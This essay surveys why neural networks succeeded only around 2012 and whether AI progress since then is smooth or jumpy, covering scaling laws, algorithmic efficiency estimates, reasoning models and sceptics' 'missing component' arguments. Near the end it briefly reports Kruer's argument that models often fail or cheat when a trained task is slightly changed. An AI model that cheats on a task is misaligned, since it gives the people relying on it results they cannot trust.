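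Before ImageNet, good labelled data had mostly been too expensive to produce, although an earlier project would also have lacked the web's supply of pictures. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began ImageNet in 2007 and eventually collected 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. She and a student calculated that labelling the pictures with student help would take more than 18 years. They finished in two years by hiring people all over the world through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

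ImageNet alone was not enough either. Li released it in 2009 and started the annual contest in 2010, but the winners in the first two years used support vector machines, an established alternative to neural networks. The 2011 winner was only slightly better than the 2010 one.

Some of the supposedly missing ideas may also have been available much earlier. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, claims that his Munich group published many of the ideas behind modern networks in 1990 and 1991. He is assessing his own work, but to the extent that he is right, the ideas existed some 20 years before computers could make use of them.

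### Hinton's four reasons

Hinton revised his diagnosis in the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, 2015). He wrote that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about why backpropagation failed, and gave four reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the starting weights badly.
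4. They used the wrong response curve for the neurons.

The first two reasons on Hinton's list are shortages of scale and the last two are missing methods, so the list supports both accounts. He didn't rank the reasons or say whether any one of them alone would have caused the failure.

Hinton's second reason, that neural networks needed a millionfold increase in computing power, can be turned into a date. Cireşan and colleagues say that computing power per euro had grown between 100-fold and 1,000-fold per decade. At those rates, a millionfold increase takes 20 to 30 years, so someone who knew in 1986 that this much was needed would have predicted success between 2006 and 2016. AlexNet came in 2012, near the middle of that range. But Hinton chose his round figure after AlexNet's success. A forecaster in 1986 would have needed that figure as well as the price trend, and only the price trend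 was public knowledge.

### Rebuilding the 1989 network

Andrej Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) comes closest to an experiment on what held neural networks back. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, then added modern methods to see how much they could improve it with the same size and amount of data. The original images are apparently lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and drew the same number of examples. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop instead of three days.

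Karpathy first changed the loss function, the formula that scores the network's mistakes, and then the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights. Next he shifted the training images by up to one pixel in each direction. Finally, he added dropout and ReLUs together. Each row from the third to the sixth keeps the changes above it.

| Version of the network | Error on test digits |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 5.00% |
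| Karpathy's rebuild | 4.09% |
| New loss function | 4.38% |
| New optimiser | 3.59% |
| Shifted training images, longer training | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLUs, longer training | 1.59% |
| Rebuild with about seven times the data, longer training | 2.74% |
| All changes and about seven times the data | 1.25% |

The new methods removed about 60% of the errors without extra data or a larger network. With them, training would have taken almost 12 days on LeCun's workstation instead of three. His team could have waited that long, so the obstacle in this case was that nobody had the ideas, or at least that nobody had combined them. More data alone removed about a third of the errors.

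Some of the individual steps are weaker evidence. The test set had only 2,007 digits, so the rise from 4.09% to 4.38% is just a few extra mistakes and could easily be chance. More than half of the total improvement came from shifting the images, which imitates a larger dataset and so could count as either a better method or more data. ReLUs on their own made no substantial difference, even though Hinton lists the wrong response curve among his four reasons.

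That result doesn't necessarily contradict Hinton. LeCun's network had only four layers, so its error signal was unlikely to vanish. Karpathy notes that many later inventions matter only in much larger networks, where they help keep training stable. His experiment probably understates, then, how much new methods contributed to a network of AlexNet's size.

After these changes Karpathy had nearly run out of easy improvements. He tried a few newer ideas, including a tiny transformer network, but none helped much. Further progress would have needed a larger network, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

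### How large was the jump in 2012?

If a missing component arrived in 2012, we might expect an unusually large jump in performance that year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examined the contest's error rates and found no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead in the logarithm of the error rate, and six years ahead in its reciprocal. The last two measures allow for the greater difficulty of cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% than from 50% to 49%.

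This finding is weak evidence against a breakthrough, because the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet. Two data points are too few to tell whether a trend is straight or curved, and AI Impacts calls the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". With so little data, even a revolutionary method could look like a few years of progress.

A gradual account would also predict the jump. Neural networks had been improving on smaller images before Hinton's team became the first to enter a deep network in the ImageNet contest, so several years of progress appeared in the results at once. The Atlantic speed record jumped in much the same way in 1919.

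### Which account fits better?

Cireşan and Karpathy each ran half of the experiment that would distinguish the two accounts. Cireşan's group used a largely old method on new hardware, while Karpathy applied new methods to a network small enough to train on 1989 hardware. Both reduced errors considerably, but on digits, which neural networks could already read. Neither tried to train a network of AlexNet's size on ImageNet using only 1989 methods. If such a network could learn well with several times as much training, the new methods only reduced the computation needed. If it failed no matter how long it trained, at least one of the new methods was an enabling component.

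Without that test, the evidence favours falling cost as the main reason for the long wait. No improvement on Karpathy's list comes close to replacing a millionfold increase in computing, and at least one celebrated method, pre-training, proved unnecessary. New methods could still have changed the date. If together they cut the computing needed for AlexNet tenfold, a hypothetical figure, cheaper computers would have provided the same benefit in about three to five years at the rates Cireşan and colleagues give.

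The two causes are also hard to separate because researchers find methods by running experiments. Karpathy could have trained his rebuilt network nearly 3,000 times in the three days that LeCun's team needed to train theirs once. Some ideas may have been missing in 1989 because computers were too slow to test them.

The falling-cost account can leave out which technology will make the most of cheaper computing. Moravec correctly identified computing power as a major obstacle, but he did not identify neural networks as the technology that would benefit most. In his replies to the commentary on his 1998 paper, he wrote that more specialised methods seemed much superior for robots.

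## Whether AI progress since 2012 is smooth or comes in jumps

Most measures of AI have improved fairly steadily since AlexNet, which seems to favour the experience-curve model. But a single discovery can also produce steady improvement. Recent evidence, though only from very small experiments, suggests that the transformer, invented in 2017, accounts for most of the gain in how efficiently developers train language models. The gain may have looked gradual because the transformer became more valuable as developers bought more compute.

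### Scaling laws and Wright's law

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's loss and the compute, data and weights that went into it. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) traces such laws to measurements from 2017, which found predictable learning curves in several tasks. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, who used it to train a model called Chinchilla:

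*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other values from training runs. *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data.

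In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use Hoffmann's values to calculate the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of training compute, *C*. The reducible part of that loss, *L* − *E*, is proportional to *C*^(−1/6.5). Each doubling of compute cuts it by about 10%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Wright's law has almost the same form as a scaling law, but it relates unit cost to cumulative production, whereas a scaling law relates reducible loss to the compute used to train a single model. A developer doesn't have to train the small models before the large one, and a newcomer with the same budget, data and methods should get the same result. Somebody willing to spend a hundred times as much on compute could therefore move far along the curve in one step, without discovering anything new.

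Cause and effect are also easier to establish than for Wright's law. AI researchers can train ten models of different sizes with the same method and compare their losses, instead of looking for a natural experiment like wartime production.

To get a date from either law, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the input is growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the reducible loss would fall by about 20% a year even if nobody invented anything. A scaling law predicts only the loss, not how much more useful the model would become.

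### Compute-equivalent gain

Each scaling law holds for one set of methods. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a model needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss with the old method and half as much with the new one, the gain is 2. Some methods have the same gain at every scale, while the gain of a scale-dependent innovation grows with the amount of compute.

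Hoffmann's advice on balancing weights and data is an example. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. For ten times the compute, their formula gives 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, many large models of the time had been trained on too little data, and smaller ones trained on more text reached a lower loss for the same compute.

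Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute this correction saves. It gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A developer who followed Hoffmann's advice for larger and larger models would therefore see a growing gain over Kaplan's advice, even though the advice had not changed. The values at large scales are uncertain, however. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the saving for the largest models of the time was only two- to fourfold.

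### An estimate of steady progress

Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the combined effect of all new training methods since 2012. They collected results for 231 language models on standard collections of text, then adjusted Hoffmann's formula so that each weight and each token counted for more in later models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

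Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, since they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years.

They separately estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer instead lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gains from different methods multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and ln 7.2 is about 20% of ln 22,000, the logarithm of the total gain. If that is right, many other improvements must have supplied the remaining four-fifths, much as they did for solar panels.

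But the researchers' formula assumes smooth progress, because it only allows efficiency to grow at a constant exponential rate. When they let the rate change once, they found a pronounced difference between the rates before and after the start of 2017, but little difference at other cut-off years. They had too little data to draw a firm conclusion. Versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted results about as well as the version they chose.

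The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its comparison of small models, Google's Flan-UL2 needed about 50 times as much training compute to score 15% on a benchmark as Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. Methods particular to one firm contributed about as much to such gains as methods that all firms shared. The 50-fold figure is probably too high, because Nvidia made Minitron by trimming a larger model, and the figure seems to leave out the compute used to train that larger model.

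### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the methods behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one feature of a model and measure how much more compute the model needs. Most of the changes they tested, such as a different optimiser or response curve, improved efficiency less than twofold. Some of the gains also overlapped, so a small modern transformer with all the changes was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, not the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even when they included other papers' estimates for methods they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

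The researchers then checked whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted each type's reducible loss to a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. An older transformer, without four of the main changes since 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, so those changes hardly affected the exponent.

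A difference in exponents makes the gain grow without limit. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) with the old method and *C*^(−*b*) with the new one. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old method needs compute in proportion to *C*^(*b*/*a*). The gain therefore grows as

*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

The measured exponents imply that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 at a fairly high loss to 29 at a lower one.

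Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The table breaks down the resulting gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of weights and data | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

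The transformer's share is therefore 72%, compared with about 20% in Ho's estimate. In Ho's formula, the transformer's advantage is nearly fixed, so any later growth in that advantage counts as progress from other sources.

### How one discovery can look like a trend

When compute budgets grow by a constant factor each year, a gain that rises as a power of compute grows by a constant percentage each year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. These models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but their efficiency doesn't improve when compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

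Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018. Ho's method would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. In McNerney's model, a technology with a single bottleneck improves in sudden steps, but growing budgets can spread the effect of one step over many years.

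The apparent trend would have been much slower without those budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results, in which the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers.

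Whether the transformer was an enabling component depends on scale. In a small model it was a useful improvement, but a developer could have done without it by using several times as much compute. At 2023 budgets, by Gundlach's figures, a developer without it would have needed 352 times as much. No ordinary project could have paid for that at the time, but budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would have increased by that factor in about four years. The wait would have been longer for larger models, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

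More compute also makes such discoveries easier to find. A method that saves little in a small trial is easy to overlook, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse in small trials but better in large ones. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten a well-tuned LSTM by a wide margin, so developers would almost certainly have noticed it before long. A forecaster who assumes the same chance of a discovery every year would therefore be wrong whenever budgets are growing quickly.

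### A long extrapolation

Gundlach's largest experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to a compute budget about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, criticised an earlier version of the study in its newsletter for a similar extrapolation of five orders of magnitude. The relation between scale and gain could change at larger scales.

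Small errors in the slopes also greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and Hoffmann's correction together still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so that conclusion is firmer than the total of 3,360 or the exact share of 72%.

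The LSTM's shallow slope may partly reflect poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. They also used to think that transformers trained badly with an older optimiser, until better settings nearly closed the gap with a newer one. But the experiments could also have understated the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and, as Ho and colleagues note, transformers may do relatively better on long passages.

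The "other changes" may account for a larger share too. One of them, mixture of experts, uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both studies the gain grew with compute.

Gundlach's total also explains less of Ho's estimate than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360-fold gain with Ho's 22,000-fold gain and find a 6.5-fold gap, but their total starts in 2012 and Ho's starts in 2014. At Ho's rate, the gain over the longer period would be more than 90,000-fold, leaving a gap of almost 30-fold.

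### Better data or better methods

Better training text may explain some of that gap. Ho's method counts it as algorithmic progress because it can't distinguish better data from methods that learn more from the same data. Epoch AI now thinks both better data and scale-dependent methods were important. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected text, material that experts write for them, and text that other models produce. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

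Separating the effects of data and methods requires training old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data. One experiment did this with published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. It compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable. The newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and dataset cut it by a factor of 15 over six years, or about 1.57 a year, well short of the factor of 44 from multiplying the two separate gains.

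Every recipe used a transformer, so the experiment doesn't test the switch from LSTMs. The small gain from recipes agrees with Gundlach's finding that changes after 2017 added little, at least in small models. Large models may be different. Careful data selection probably helps small models most, because they can't absorb as much, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became counterproductive at high compute. Many newer methods help mainly by preventing very large training runs from failing, a benefit that wouldn't appear in small runs.

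Byrnes also thinks that methods have improved slowly since the transformer. He guesses that, apart from Hoffmann's correction, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold. He checks this against nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, which matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular machines and 8 from better data.

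Only the 600-fold total comes from records. Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account could fit that total, and other combinations would fit equally well. He also says he has never trained a language model. He takes much of his evidence from Gundlach's study, so his agreement with it is not independent support.

If much of the progress did come from data, it resembles the fall in solar panel prices, because both came from many people making small improvements. But progress from data, unlike solar manufacturing, depends on a limited stock of human writing. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that developers who run short of good text must repeat it or generate more, and that poorly filtered artificial text can amplify a model's biases.

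Estimates of the overall pace are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds annual gains of about fivefold and fourfold using two families of Meta's LLaMA models as references, but it lacks the data to test whether the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess includes training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, which Ho and Gundlach leave out.

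### The change of pace in 2024

Loss and efficiency matter mainly to developers, while users care about what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, at about 15 points a year.

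The first reasoning models appeared five months later. Developers train these models to write out many intermediate steps before answering. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

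| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | No | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the best earlier model. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, that was about 13 months of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts looked for in its survey of jumps. The faster rate afterwards mattered more, because by June 2026 the best model was nearly 26 points ahead of o1-mini, while the earlier rate would have added about 10.

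The two dates for the acceleration differ slightly. The best score hardly moved between March 2023 and April 2024, then rose by 2.4 points in just over two months without any reasoning model. Something other than reasoning models may have caused some of the acceleration. But few models set a new record in those months, and each score has a margin of error of several points, so the data don't give a precise date.

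Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability, fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so these results don't prove there was a sudden break.

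The three measures that accelerated all lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers for reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, which may explain the difference. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up.

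### Time horizons and their limit

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the full record since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

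The horizon can rise exponentially without an equally dramatic change inside the model. Suppose a task consists of equally hard steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If its error rate falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. In this simplified picture, the horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves.

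By 2026 the most capable models were close to the limit of what METR could measure reliably. METR corrected its method in March, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's figures therefore can't show whether progress in 2026 continued at the same rate or jumped.

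In a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR relied partly on its own judgement. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, and saw a significant risk of even faster progress. Outsiders can't check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

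Even if a model's loss falls smoothly, particular abilities can seem to arrive all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, performance stayed near zero over a wide range of scales and then rose steeply.

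Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If larger models raise the accuracy on each digit from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A metric that gives credit for each correct digit would show steadier progress.

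Schaeffer's group tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit, the improvement became smooth. With many more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance, although they had scored zero on a shorter test. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. The group also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

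This explains many of the sharp curves, but they still matter, because a customer who needs a correct total gains nothing from four correct digits out of five. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore a reasonable measure of the viability threshold, though a poor guide to what changed inside the model. Some jumps also remain when the metric gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous metrics.

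Gradual improvement can also make a new training method work. Reinforcement learning reinforces a model's correct answers, so the model must already produce some. If a model tries each problem 64 times and succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, it will solve only about 6% of the problems at least once. At a 5% success rate, it will solve about 96% of them at least once. The move to reasoning models in 2024 may have depended on crossing a threshold of this kind. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became important at around the scale of GPT-4. Forethought also considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because reasoning training follows several other stages that affect how well it works.

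## The argument that AI still lacks a component

Many people accept that AI models are improving quickly but doubt that this improvement will lead to AGI. They think developers are getting better at something other than what AGI needs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Current AI systems lack some ability that people have.
2. AGI needs that ability.
3. More compute, more data and incremental work on today's methods will not supply it.
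4. Nobody can schedule the discovery that will.

A missing ability doesn't by itself imply a missing component. Solar panels could not compete with coal in 1980, and many small improvements were enough to change that. The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that scale and incremental work will fail. The claim about scheduling matters too, because needing a discovery that researchers will probably make within a few years would hardly change a forecast.

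### What might be missing

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, thinks the main obstacle is that language models can't learn on the job. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. The model can still use the text in its context window, which is what it can take in at once, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try. People also learn from far fewer examples than models do. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

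By December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress*, he expected developers to release early forms of continual learning within about a year, but thought that matching the human ability to learn this way might take another five to ten years. On that forecast, a long period of improvement would follow the discovery, as it did with solar cells.

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He proposes training networks on video and other sensory data to predict the important features of what comes next instead of every detail. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

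Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, thinks AGI needs a different kind of learning algorithm, one that keeps changing its own weights as it acts. A language model first learns to imitate text. According to Byrnes, imitation can't produce a continual learner, because what a person does next year depends on what they learn in the meantime, and the only practical way to predict that is to run a similar learning process. He also doubts that later stages of training can fix the problem. Others reply that models already learn continually while developers train them, and that developers freeze the weights mainly for practical reasons. For example, if a model kept learning from each customer, every customer would need a separate copy of a model that its developer will replace within months.

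Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* suggests that AI can't form new concepts. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced separate laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations, which also implied that radio waves exist. A system trained to predict electromagnetic measurements might have matched the data perfectly without suggesting radio waves.

AI may also lack many components rather than one. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski (2025) debated whether AGI is likely within a few years. Benson-Tilsen argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search, and that people have discovered only a few of them.

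These candidates overlap, since a system that learned quickly from experience would presumably also build a model of its surroundings. But none has a specification like Kao's for optical fibre, so it is hard to say how close current systems are to having the missing ability, or even whether they already have it.

### Abilities that models later gained

Predictions about what language models can't do have a poor record. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the end of the year.

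The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a better test of the abilities that sceptics say are missing. A model plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games. On the foundation's standard software, which makes scores comparable, the best score at release was 0.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can't learn how a new environment works from a little experience.

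Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context window. The same model gained 37 percentage points from better handling of its notes. In these games, at least, good notes can help more than Patel's saxophone analogy suggests.

Still, the games are small and self-contained, and each has a definite way to win. A player doesn't need to retain what it learned for months afterward, pick up the unwritten habits of a workplace or decide which problem is worth solving. Developers also knew from March what kind of game to expect and could have trained their models on similar ones. High scores may therefore show only that models can master this kind of game, not that they can learn anything a person can.

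Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, makes this objection more generally, arguing that AI companies can teach a model almost any specific task that has a clear measure of success, but that a small change to the task often makes the model fail or cheat. Kruer also points out that software companies still employ weak programmers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. This is relevant evidence, though companies are slow to reorganise and programmers do more than benchmarks measure. Even observers impressed by AI progress notice a gap between intelligence and usefulness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in the weekly newsletter *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but was a step back in many forms of usefulness.

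Some sceptics go further and say that models have made no progress on the missing ability. In early 2025 the AI researcher Thane Ruthenis said this about a group of skills including innovation, reliability and solving unfamiliar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that steady progress could look the same. If GPT-2 were four standard deviations worse than the average person at innovation, and each later generation improved by one, then three generations later the models would still be worse than average and users would still see no innovations.

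Kokotajlo also asked what would change Ruthenis's mind. Ruthenis first suggested the invention of a new field of science, which human researchers rarely manage either. He then proposed a more practical test: whether a model could solve harder research problems the longer it worked, with little extra human attention. Tests like this are more useful than a list of failures because they can show progress before AGI arrives.

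### Whether AGI needs the missing ability

By definition, AGI must be able to do jobs that people learn through experience, but it might do them differently. A model that has read every manual and can try a task a thousand times may not need to learn from five examples. Transformative AI has an even looser requirement, since AI could change the economy without matching people at everything.

Demski relies on a version of this reply. He accepts that language models may keep some basic limitations, but argues that they only need the abilities that speed up AI research. They could then help researchers find whatever else is missing.

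How much they would help depends on how the parts of research fit together. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and every project needs all the parts, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half the work a thousand times as fast, the whole job gets done slightly less than twice as fast. A tenfold speedup requires AI to accelerate more than 90% of the work. Steve Newman, a software engineer, used this reasoning in 2025 to argue that a tenfold speedup would require something close to AGI.

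One reader of Newman's essay replied that researchers can change what they work on. Suppose two lines of research are equally useful, and AI speeds up one 30-fold but can't help with the other. If every advance needs both, research speeds up less than twofold. If either is enough on its own, researchers can concentrate on the faster one and get up to 30 times as much done, though diminishing returns would reduce the gain.

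Demski's reply is weakest if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, models can't come up with new ideas. AI could then write code and run experiments very quickly, but human researchers would still have to decide what to try. Experiments also take compute, which faster programming doesn't provide.

### Whether scale and incremental work can supply it

An opinion article in Fortune (February 2025) said that simply scaling up compute and data no longer brought massive improvements. It described test-time compute, which gives a model longer to reason before it answers, as the next thing to try. Reasoning models had already appeared five months earlier, and the best models have improved much faster since then. The article may have been right about scaling, but it would have been a mistake to infer that AI progress was about to slow.

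Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) gave a more detailed version of the pessimistic view. He expected language models to keep improving, but in ways that had less and less to do with general intelligence. He thought reinforcement learning would make them reliable at fixed tasks with easily checked answers, but that they would fail outside those tasks. In his view, models can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, and very similar problems, and people overestimate how well models generalise because they don't know what the data contain.

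Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 23 months earlier, and GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 after another six months. By that measure he was wrong. But he had expected "meaningless benchmark jumps", and his prediction was mainly about models with far more compute in their initial training. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released was a reasoning model, so it didn't test that prediction directly.

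His forecast for mathematics is more important, because he said that if longer reasoning led to AI solving mathematics, which he didn't expect, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This result comes close enough to Ruthenis's exception to weaken his case considerably, although one proof with a human collaborator doesn't mean that AI has solved mathematics.

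Kruer had already answered this kind of evidence in September 2026, after OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Kruer considers pure mathematics the best possible case for AI, because the theorem defines exactly what counts as success and Lean can check the proof. In most other fields, somebody has to define success, which can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer informally estimates that a typical processor design project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for each one who works on the design itself.

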